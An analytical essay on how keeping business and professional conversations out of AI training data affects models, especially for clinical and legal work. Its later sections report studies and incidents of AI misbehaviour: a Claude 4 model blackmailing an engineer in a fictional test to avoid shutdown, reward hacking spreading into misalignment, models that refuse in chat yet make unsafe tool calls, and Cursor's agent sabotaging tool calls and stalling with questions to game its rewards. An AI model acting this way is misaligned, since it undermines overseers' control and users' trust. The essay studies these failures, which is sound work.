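Laypeople's requests are no easier to handle than professionals', because patients and tenants often leave out the facts that matter most. The model has to ask for those facts, and some evidence suggests that models do this badly. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models on 65 high-stakes legal cases, and four attorneys each reviewed ten transcripts in their own fields. In immigration cases, the chatbots failed to collect enough information about people's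 situations and goals. Their muddled advice included steps that could make migrants more visible to officials who want to deport them. Forty transcripts is a small sample. Still, conversations with lawyers might never have exposed this failure, because an immigration lawyer would probably have supplied the missing facts at the start.

Something similar may happen in medicine. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes earlier research in which people chatted with dermatologists posing as a chatbot. These participants sent more messages and answered more questions than people who chatted with language models, presumably because the dermatologists asked more. Conversations with patients and tenants therefore give a model useful practice at getting missing information, but little practice at working through a complete set of records for an expert.

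### Health questions on individual plans

The largest published figures on health come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). It reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week, and that over 40 million people do so every day. It puts the total at billions of healthcare messages a week. Chatterji and colleagues reported 18 billion weekly ChatGPT messages for July 2025, and 5% of that would be about 900 million. Either ChatGPT use had roughly doubled by the time of the health report, or "billions" is too high.

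OpenAI doesn't divide these messages between patients and professionals, or between individual and business plans. Some of its details suggest that patients sent them. For example, Americans send up to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, mostly the sort of questions people ask when they compare plans or dispute a bill.

OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence of lay use than it looks. If clinics open only on weekdays, those hours make up 45 of the week's 168, so 73% of conversations would fall outside them even if they were spread evenly around the clock. Anthropic's data are slightly stronger evidence because they compare subjects. Anthropic found that outside the workweek, use of Claude's chat and Cowork products shifts from business correspondence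 and slide decks towards medical questions, emotional support and investment advice.

The 2025 study of ChatGPT's individual plans gives only an upper limit for the share of messages about health. It has a single category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so it counts questions about chemotherapy together with questions about face cream. Chatterji and colleagues place this category within Practical Guidance, which accounts for about 28% of all messages. Tutoring and how-to advice, also part of Practical Guidance, account for 18.7% of all messages, so the category that includes health must account for less than 10%. The study doesn't report doctors' messages separately either.

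In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026 into 12 kinds of request. Nearly one in five involved assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition. Requests for general information were the largest group, and these also concentrated on specific treatments and conditions. According to a news summary, *chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs*, the researchers left out enterprise, educational and commercial accounts, so the sample covers similar kinds of account to the pool of conversations left for alignment training.

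A question about a particular treatment could come from a patient, a nurse or a pharmacy student, so a professional would be hardest to recognise in these conversations, which are the largest group.

Some patients give chatbots documents written by professionals. OpenAI describes Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease and used ChatGPT to summarise notes from his medical visits, find trends in his lab results and prepare an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay. If people like him use individual plans and leave training on, the pool contains some real clinical notes. Training on such conversations can teach a model to explain a doctor's notes to a patient, which is valuable, but gives it no practice at writing them.

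### Legal questions in chat logs

The 2025 ChatGPT study has no legal category, so it doesn't show what share of messages on individual plans concern the law. Legal questions are presumably spread across how-to advice, requests for specific information and several kinds of writing.

The best description of what people ask comes from *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026), which studied 2,122 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chats mentioned earlier. Mohseni and Spanakis deliberately included a high proportion of legal conversations, so their results describe the kinds of legal request but not how common legal requests are. A language model labelled 1,367 of the conversations as having some legal content.

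| Main request | Conversations | Share of legal conversations | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on rights and options | 712 | 52.1% | Can my landlord evict me? |
| Information or explanation | 293 | 21.4% | How do civil and criminal law differ? |
| Help with a procedure | 180 | 13.2% | How do I file an appeal? |
| Drafting a document | 137 | 10.0% | Write a termination clause |
| Other | 26 | 1.9% | Make a quiz about contract law |
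| Reviewing a document | 19 | 1.4% | What does this clause mean? |

In more than half of these conversations, users ask about their own situation, like the tenant asking about the lease. Users mainly ask the model to review a document in only 19, and the sample question in that row could as easily have come from a tenant as from a lawyer. The median message is 51 words long, and the median conversation has two messages. A 60-page contract would have several hundred times as many words as the median message.

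Immigration was the most common main topic among people who wanted guidance, at 14.1%, but intellectual property, business law and tax together made up 33.1%. Some of those requests may come from lawyers or accountants, and others surely come from small business owners who can't afford to hire one. The labels don't record the user's profession, and the two people who checked a sample of the labels had backgrounds in computer science, so they might not have noticed a lawyer's phrasing.

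The small number of document reviews is weak evidence of how many happen on private accounts. A lawyer could hardly share a client's contract in a public collection, but might review many such contracts on a private, paid ChatGPT account.

### Clinicians and lawyers on business plans

The business data have the same problem with categories. The classifier in *How Organizations Use AI*, the ChatGPT Enterprise study described earlier, puts legal and regulatory questions under "advice", alongside careers and personal finance. Chatterji and colleagues found that executives were relatively more likely than other staff to ask them. Some of the excluded legal messages must come from managers asking whether a rule applies to them, much as a small business owner would on an individual plan.

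The lawyer's contract review could easily fall into a different category, since the list includes documentation and technical writing but nothing specifically for contracts. A doctor's work is even harder to find. The health categories cover symptoms, test results, treatments, nutrition and exercise, which all suit a patient, but none is for clinical notes. A discharge summary would probably count as documentation, so even a precise count of health messages on business plans could miss most of what a hospital doctor does with the model.

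Among people in clinical roles on these accounts, the most common job title that the study prints is "CRA", at 5.6%. This is probably short for clinical research associate, someone who monitors drug trials. "Physician" accounts for 1.4%, but doctors have many different titles, so their real share is probably higher. In legal roles, associate attorney, legal counsel and paralegal each account for just under 3%, which suggests a mixture of law firms and companies' own legal departments. On this evidence, ChatGPT Enterprise holds quite a lot of legal staff's work, but most doctors may write their notes elsewhere.

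They may do that in specialised software instead. OpenAI gives the example of Margie Albers, a family doctor in rural Montana, who uses Oracle Clinical Assist to draft her visit notes. The product runs on OpenAI's models, so her patients' details presumably reach OpenAI under commercial terms even if she never opens ChatGPT. This is only one example, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many notes doctors draft with such products.

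The Anthropic Economic Index doesn't fill this gap either. Appel and colleagues report that in November 2025 healthcare tasks were more common in the Claude app, where people looked for advice or information on personal matters, than in the API. They give no percentage for healthcare and don't mention legal tasks in that comparison. If the result is read as a topic count, excluding API traffic raises healthcare's share of the pool, as in the invented example above.

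The Index labels tasks, not people, so it can classify a patient's question about a rash as a dermatologist's task. Belshaw, in *The occupational classification of a conversation does not necessarily mean the user*, quotes a related result from Anthropic's first edition of the Index, which found that use peaked in occupations that require roughly a bachelor's degree and was lower in those that require extensive training, such as medicine and law. If many of the remaining medical conversations came from patients, doctors' own use was even lower.

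### Why confidentiality matters more here than in coding

The main rule in American healthcare is the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a federal regulation. It allows a hospital or medical practice to give identifiable patient information to an outside company working for it only if a written contract, called a business associate agreement, limits what the company may do with the information. Individual chatbot plans don't come with such a contract.

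The rule applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, but not to patients. A patient can therefore paste the potassium result into ChatGPT Free and leave training on without breaking the rule, and the text can then enter the pool. A doctor who did the same with the patient's name attached would very probably break the law.

The main confidentiality rule for American lawyers is Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. With some exceptions, it forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent. In 2024, the association's ethics committee applied the rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee concluded that lawyers need the client's informed consent before they enter such information into a tool that learns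 from what its users type, which would include an individual plan with training switched on.

Some customers want more protection than a ban on training. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved API customers zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store prompts and replies after answering, with limited exceptions. Hospitals and law firms are obvious candidates. The company can't later train on conversations it hasn't kept, even if the customer changes its mind, and usage studies based on stored transcripts won't include them. The usage studies don't report how much legal or medical traffic is covered by zero data retention.

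Employers also keep their code secret, so confidentiality alone doesn't set law and medicine apart. But programmers can do much the same work on code they own, while few people write discharge summaries in their spare time. A developer who works on a bank's software may also build an app at home, run into many of the same kinds of bugs, and share that code with anyone. Medical and law students add some examples to the pool when they practise on invented patients and clients, but those cases are usually tidier than a real patient's records.

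Permission is also harder to get. A programmer who owns a project can agree to training without asking anyone, while a doctor or lawyer needs a contract or the consent of someone else, who has little to gain from giving it. For these reasons, the loss view is stronger for clinical records and client files than for code. The usage studies don't contain the numbers for an estimate like the earlier ones for coding, but clinical and client work could well lose a much larger share than coding does.

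### Doctors and lawyers who use personal accounts

One objection is that professionals don't always follow the rules, and can often get help from a personal account without breaking them. OpenAI cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. In the same survey, 21% used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, and 12% used it to help with diagnosis. Another survey found that 46% of nurses and 41% of pharmacists used generative AI at work at least once a week.

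These percentages cover AI of any kind, and OpenAI doesn't report which accounts people used. The 21% could include both a doctor who drafts notes in Oracle's software and one who pastes them into ChatGPT Plus. The survey therefore shows plenty of demand for help with clinical documents, but not how many of those documents remain available for training.

Doctors can lawfully ask a lot on a personal account if they leave out anything that could identify the patient. OpenAI describes an immunologist, Oral Alpan, whose patient's rare food allergy improved after the patient started an eczema drug. Before publishing their research, Alpan and a colleague gave GPT-5 Pro a description of the case without identifying details to see whether it could make the connection. It ranked the same drug first. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of account they used, but an individual subscriber could have asked the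 same question, which is harder than most of what patients ask.

This is the best case for the retention view in medicine, because it shows that difficult clinical reasoning can reach the pool without a patient's records. With hundreds of millions of health messages a week, clinicians wouldn't need to send a large proportion of them. If one message in a thousand came from a clinician at work, 900 million messages would include 900,000 of theirs. (The proportion is invented.)

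These messages probably lack the paperwork. Among work-related chat and Cowork conversations, Anthropic found that those matched to pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks. That would fit quick questions about doses or drug interactions better than long reviews of patients' records. Some of the people asking may not be pharmacists, but clinicians who used personal accounts and took confidentiality seriously would probably ask short questions with no names in them.

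The evidence on lawyers is thinner. None of the usage studies reports how many lawyers use individual plans for client work, and the surveys of unapproved AI use quoted earlier cover employees in general. Legal staff on business plans took up Codex quickly in 2026, but conversations on those plans are already outside the training pool.

Lawyers can also ask general questions about the law, or describe a case as a hypothetical if nobody could work out who the client is. Contract review is harder to disguise, since the names, prices and unusual terms are often what the lawyer needs help with. A lawyer who works alone and can't justify a business plan might buy Claude Pro and switch training off. That would address the ethics committee's main worry about tools that learn from their users, but it would also mean the contract couldn't be used for training.

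## Can the missing work be replaced or corrected for?

A company doesn't have to train on its business customers' text to find out how much coding or legal work they do. For its *B2B Signals* figures, OpenAI used automated systems to sort de-identified business messages and published only aggregate results. It says no employee looked at an individual firm's data for the analysis. Anthropic counts the tasks in its API traffic in a similar way, so both companies can work out which tasks are underrepresented in the trainable pool, though making up the shortage is harder.

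### Reweighting the conversations that remain

To reweight the pool, a company gives each example in a category the weight q/p, where p is the category's share of the pool and q is its target share of the training data. For instance, raising coding from 10% to 20% means counting every coding conversation twice and every other conversation about 0.89 times.

Large weights have a cost, because the result then depends heavily on a few conversations. A formula from survey statistics estimates the share of the sample that remains effective:

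1 / Σ(q²/p),

where the sum runs over all the categories. (The sum is the average squared weight, which is 1 when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more unequal.) If the effective share is 20%, a million weighted conversations are worth about as much as 200,000 drawn directly from the target mix.

The table applies the formula to coding against everything else.

| Coding's share of the pool | Target share | Weight on coding | Weight on everything else | Share of the sample that remains effective |
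|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 44% | 10.5 | 0.58 | 20% |
| 36% | 44% | 1.22 | 0.88 | 97% |
| 3% | 5% | 1.67 | 0.98 | 99% |

In the first row, the sum is 0.44²/0.042 + 0.56²/0.958, or about 4.9, and one divided by 4.9 is about 20%.

The first two rows only illustrate the method, because their shares come from different companies and count different things. The 4.2% is a share of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans, the 36% a share of conversations in the Claude app, and the 44% a share of requests to Claude's API. The third row uses the earlier rough estimates for ChatGPT, in which coding made up 3% of individual chat and, if business plans hold 30% of conversations, 5% of all chat. Restoring that mix has almost no downside. Reweighting has a large downside only when a company wants training data that looks very different from the pool, as it might for a model built mainly for programmers.

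Instead of weighting conversations, a company with plenty of them can also draw more of the kinds it wants. In the first row, a million conversations include 42,000 about coding, enough for a training set of about 95,000 conversations that is 44% coding, without counting any example more than once. The company would discard nine-tenths of the sample, but that hardly matters if it has hundreds of millions more conversations.

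The formula is only a rough guide for training, since statisticians designed it for estimating averages. It may be too optimistic when the weights are large, because a model that trains on the same conversation ten times can memorise it without getting better at similar ones.

### What weights can't restore

Reweighting can't restore a task that is missing from the pool, and it works almost as badly for very rare tasks. Suppose a task makes up one in 100,000 conversations and the company wants it to make up one in 100. In a sample of a million, ten conversations would have to stand in for 10,000, and the effective size of the whole sample would fall to about 9% of its actual size.

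Weighting by category also does not change the mix of conversations within each category. A question about one line of code and an hour-long repair of a company's codebase both count as coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that long repairs make up a tenth of the coding conversations in the pool and half of the coding conversations on business plans. Raising coding from 4.2% to 44% of the training data still leaves nine short questions for every repair. The company could make repairs a separate category, but each repair would then count 52 times, and the effective sample size would fall to about 8% of the actual size.

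Companies can also give more weight to difficult work, whatever its topic. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company, which makes an AI code editor, gave its coding agent Composer 2 a growing proportion of hard problems in the later stages of training. It judged difficulty by signs such as how many turns the agent's attempts took and how much reasoning they contained. This method doesn't require anyone to label the problems, but it doesn't separate professional work from other hard work, so a hard homework exercise would get the same extra weight as a software repair at a bank.

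Reweighting therefore suits ordinary coding much better than discharge summaries or contract reviews, which may be nearly absent from the pool.

### Tasks written by experts

A complete substitute for a professional conversation would include a realistic task and the reaction of someone who needed the result. Experts can supply the task much more easily than the reaction. A lawyer can invent a supply contract with a badly drafted liability clause, but can't easily invent what happens three weeks later when the other side's lawyer finds the mistake.

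*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely tasks written by experts can resemble real work. It presents OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average and based them on work they had done. At least three people, and on average five, reviewed each task. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours, and about two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one file that the model has to use. In these respects, the tasks look much more like the excluded work than most chats in the pool do.

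To grade the results, the researchers asked experts in the relevant occupation to rank two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested in 2025, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of cases. Comparisons like these could also be used to train a reward model, but the data would be noisy because the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time and cost much less.

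Money probably isn't the main obstacle. Patwardhan and colleagues value the average task at $391, based on the time it takes and the median wage in the occupation, so doing all 1,320 tasks once would cost about $517,000. That is close to Lambert's figure for a smaller data contract. The true cost would be much higher, because this estimate leaves out reviewing and grading, and experts with 14 years' experience earn more than the median. Even at several times that price, an AI company could afford many such collections.

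A variety of tasks is harder to buy. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and the 220 tasks that OpenAI published cover 14% of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the researchers counted. Experts who are asked for representative work will presumably also leave out the unusual requests that come up once a year.

The tasks also leave out some of the work that distinguishes business traffic. The researchers excluded tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. These rules would exclude a discharge summary based on a real patient's records, and probably a repair that depends on what a colleague remembers about the system. A company that commissioned training data under the same rules would therefore leave part of the gap unfilled.

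GDPval requests are also clearer than many real ones. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. This is a problem for the replacement view, because models still need practice with unclear requests and don't get it from experts' careful instructions. A company could fix this fairly easily by asking the experts to write vaguer ones.

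### Grading rules written by doctors

HealthBench, another OpenAI test, uses written criteria instead of comparisons. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, about ten per conversation. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For the patient with the slightly high potassium reading, one criterion might give credit for asking about blood pressure drugs, and another might deduct points for saying the result is certainly harmless.

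A model can then apply the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 did the grading and agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Written criteria are attractive for reinforcement learning because, once doctors have written them, a company can grade any number of new answers without asking the doctors again.

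Criteria can also test for behaviour that a count of correct facts would miss. One of HealthBench's seven themes is whether the model looks for missing context, which chatbots failed to do in the immigration cases described earlier. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average, and that they were still unreliable at seeking context and handling emergencies. Those were 2025 models, but the result shows doctors can find such failures without anyone reading a hospital's chats.

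Paying doctors to write the model's answers looks less promising. When physicians answered HealthBench conversations without AI, they scored lower than the best models of the time. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the scores are a poor measure of their medical ability. Still, the results suggest that a company may get more from doctors by having them write grading criteria instead of answers.

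The first HealthBench covers patients better than clinicians. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues audited it and five other public sets of health questions in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), and classed its conversations as simulated. Their classifier attributed 1,327 of 20,034 queries in the six sets to healthcare professionals. Even if all 1,327 came from HealthBench, they would make up about 27% of it.

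Documents were even rarer, with only 110 of the remaining 18,707 queries (0.6%) including text copied directly from a medical record. Rajkomar and colleagues studied tests rather than training data, and they had already removed the professionals' queries. But patients also bring such documents to chatbots, so the audit shows that people who assemble substitutes can easily miss a kind of work that real users do.

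OpenAI has since made a test closer to the work the contracts exclude. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes this test, HealthBench Professional, as 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply to a clinician. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists writing and documentation as one of the test's three areas, so it can cover tasks like the discharge summary. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third come from sessions in which they tried to make the models fail. OpenAI also reweighted by difficulty again, including the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared.

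GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on this test by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, compared with 43.7 for doctors who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, so outside results would be more convincing. One known weakness of automated graders is that an answer's length can influence them, as *InclusionMed* notes, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. Without such an adjustment, a model trained against the grader might just learn to write longer answers.

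The Clinicians product itself reduces the number of conversations available for training. It is free to verified American physicians, pharmacists and some nurses, but OpenAI says it won't train on chats in it. A doctor who used to ask about drug interactions on ChatGPT Plus may now ask there instead.

OpenAI has another source of doctors' reactions. Before the launch, doctors tried the product in 6,924 conversations during their everyday clinical work and rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate. Their ratings are closer to real feedback than a written test is, because they were using the product for actual work. But if each conversation counts once, the trial produced only about 28 failures for a model to learn from. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses in total, which is a much better supply of judgements, although most presumably came from people who were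 paid to review an answer and didn't need one themselves.

### Practice environments and staff sessions

Besides a task, an agent needs an environment to act in. For coding, a company can give it a copy of a codebase on an isolated computer, let it edit files and run commands, and score the result. Cursor trained Composer 2 this way. The agent had the same kinds of tools as in the real product, and Cursor ran a second copy of its servers so that the tools would work properly during training. Cursor chose a mix of problems to reflect what its customers most often do, as the replacement view recommends.

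The result is the best evidence for that view. Cursor started with an openly available model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0% on Cursor's own test of software engineering. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3%, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.4. Some of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training on a large collection of code, not just from practice in the environments. Still, Cursor got close to the best coding models of early 2026 mainly through public-style data and simulated sessions.

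The tasks in the CursorBench test come from Cursor engineers' real sessions with coding agents. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used public test. The task descriptions are much shorter than those in public tests, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055.

In one CursorBench task, an engineer reports that a program ended with an error even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with the server logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs. An expert could write a task like this from scratch, but would probably be tempted to mention the conversion tool.

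Staff sessions contain real tasks, vague as they often are, and the employer can give itself permission to use them. Cursor uses its own engineers' sessions to test models, whereas GitHub used Microsoft employees' Copilot sessions for training. Both sources are narrow. Cursor's engineers mostly work on Cursor, and a model trained on their sessions might get very good at working the way one company does.

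Environments for work other than coding are less developed. *InclusionMed* describes CHI-Bench, which tests agents on 75 cases of American healthcare administration, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The same approach could produce training tasks, because a program can check whether the agent filled in the right fields, though checking whether a letter to an anxious patient was kind would be harder.

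### Simulated users

A company can also produce whole conversations very cheaply by having one model play the user while another does the work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic such simulated users are. The study used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps customers change flights or return purchases. It compared 451 people playing the customers with 31 models in the same role.

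The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all their details at once, showed little real uncertainty, and tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, gave overall scores that were too high by 18% of the rating scale.

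Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing users, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did worse than the best general ones.

The comparison may even overstate how closely the simulators match real customers. The human participants were paid to play a customer, and none of them risked missing a flight. Real customers might get angrier or give up sooner.

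*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so a company can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. They were least accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

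Both studies examined how simulated users affect tests, and neither trained a model on the conversations. But an agent trained with agreeable simulated customers will probably be less prepared for people who contradict themselves or complain. Simulated users are probably a better source of varied requests than of reactions. This also fits the earlier finding that simulated feedback is unusually clear and specific.

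Checking results with a program doesn't solve this. In τ-bench, the agent passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state, even if a customer who got a refund would never want to use the agent again. Zhou and colleagues found that this score was only weakly related to how people rated the conversation.

### Training on live coding sessions

Cursor has trained on real users' reactions since before Composer 2. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a small share of them provides a lot of feedback.

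In a simplified version of the method, the model gets 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Part of what the model learned was when not to make a suggestion. That would be hard to learn from experts' tasks, since each one begins with a request for help.

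Feedback on an agent is less clear-cut, because users don't accept or reject every step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects it. The company releases a version of Composer in the product and tracks how users respond, including whether they keep its edits or send a dissatisfied message. It turns these responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it again. A full cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from user sessions.

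Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. After live training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error. It also doesn't compare live training with the same amount of extra practice in simulated sessions, so it's unclear whether real users' reactions were necessary.

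Cursor says it does this because "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." That agrees well with the studies of simulated customers, though Cursor is describing its own product.

Training on real reactions can also reward the wrong behavior. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken tool request on purpose when it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases. The second case is especially difficult for alignment training because companies often want an agent to ask before it acts, and the record of a single session might not show why it asked.

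Live training doesn't avoid the exclusion of business data either. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on people's code, prompts and actions only if they have switched off Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from switching it off. Except for teams that choose to share their data, the reactions come from individual users, as they do at OpenAI and Anthropic.

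For coding, individual users may be good enough stand-ins for business customers, because many of them are professionals and a failed program annoys people in much the same way at home and at work. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are also exploring whether to train versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code can differ from the general pattern, and they think real sessions suit this better than simulated ones. If they are right, some of what a model could learn from business customers is specific to each business and can't be replaced with data from other people.

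As agents take on longer jobs, users will react less often. But Cursor expects each reaction to be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Medicine and law have no published equivalent of this kind of training. A hospital doctor who corrects an AI-drafted discharge summary before signing it is doing much the same thing as a programmer who rewrites an agent's edit. But if the AI company never sees the correction, it has to pay another doctor to guess what it was.

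## Does the missing work change how models behave?

Excluding business conversations affects a model's behaviour only if what the model learns on one kind of task fails to carry over to another. If a model that learns to admit uncertainty about a patient's rash also admits it when writing a discharge summary, the lack of hospital conversations does little harm.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f₀ of cases before alignment training, and training lowers this to f₁ on the tasks it practises. If a proportion t of the improvement carries over, the share on an unpractised task is

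f₀ − t(f₀ − f₁).

With f₀ at 20% and f₁ at 2%, the model misbehaves on the unpractised task in 2% of cases if all of the improvement carries over, 11% if half does, and 20% if none does. (These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the model starts out equally bad at both tasks.)

The excluded conversations are more often agent sessions, and more often come from professionals, than those in the trainable pool. Recent experiments mostly test the first difference, by checking whether a model that behaves well in chat also behaves well when using tools.

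### Refusing in chat and acting anyway

A model that declines a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law and gave them to five openly available models. Each harmful request came in three versions, one as plain chat and two with tools, such as a patient-record lookup.

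Under normal prompting, models with tools made unsafe calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

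Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found conversations in which a model refused a request but still took the forbidden action. They tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields, including law and pharmaceuticals. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it requested forbidden clinical data. There were still 219 such cases when the standing instructions told models to check that each action was authorised. The study planned about 4,500 runs that combined those instructions with a forbidden request, so the rate was about 5% if the count covers all of them.

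Both studies include fields where the contracts may remove a lot of professional work, but neither varied the models' training data, so they can't show whether more professional conversations would have helped. For some models, better instructions were enough. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat, and a safety reminder lowered that rate to 3%, though Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%. The users in these tests also wanted something harmful, whereas most business users presumably want help with their jobs.

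### Training on written refusals

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did vary the training. They trained seven small open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool call. They then gave the models a tool that could fetch a web page and tested them on 296 other harmful requests.

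The refusals carried over in three models. The share of harmful requests for which the model used the tool fell from about 70% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes-3, and from 90% to 28% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still used the tool for about 95% or more of harmless requests.

The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one used the tool for only 81% of harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different one.

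A company that trains only on chat could therefore get some of the benefit for agents without any agent data, but these models still acted on many harmful requests. The tool could only read web pages, and refusals might carry over differently to tools that send money or change medical records.

### What chat training missed in Claude 4

Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other parts of the training might have encouraged it, or alignment training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about AI.

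They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Anthropic's alignment data at the time was ordinary chat, with no examples of agents using tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues described a similar pattern in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). A model's misbehaviour grew out of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. Chat training can therefore fail to remove bad behaviour in agents, as well as to prevent it.

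These results support the loss view's premise that a model behaves best in situations like those it was trained on. They don't show that business contracts caused the problem, because Anthropic could have written agent scenarios itself when it trained Claude 4, and it later did.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of additional training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

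| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with replies that avoid the bad action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

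Training on the advice chats produced the same improvement as training on the largest set of scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The chats contained no agent tasks, and the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. This is the best evidence that reasoning learned in chat can improve how a model behaves as an agent.

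But Claude wrote both sides of the advice chats, guided by Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, mattered most. Without it, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. Real conversations would have supplied the dilemmas but not the rewritten replies, so the quality of the replies may matter more than which accounts the prompts come from.

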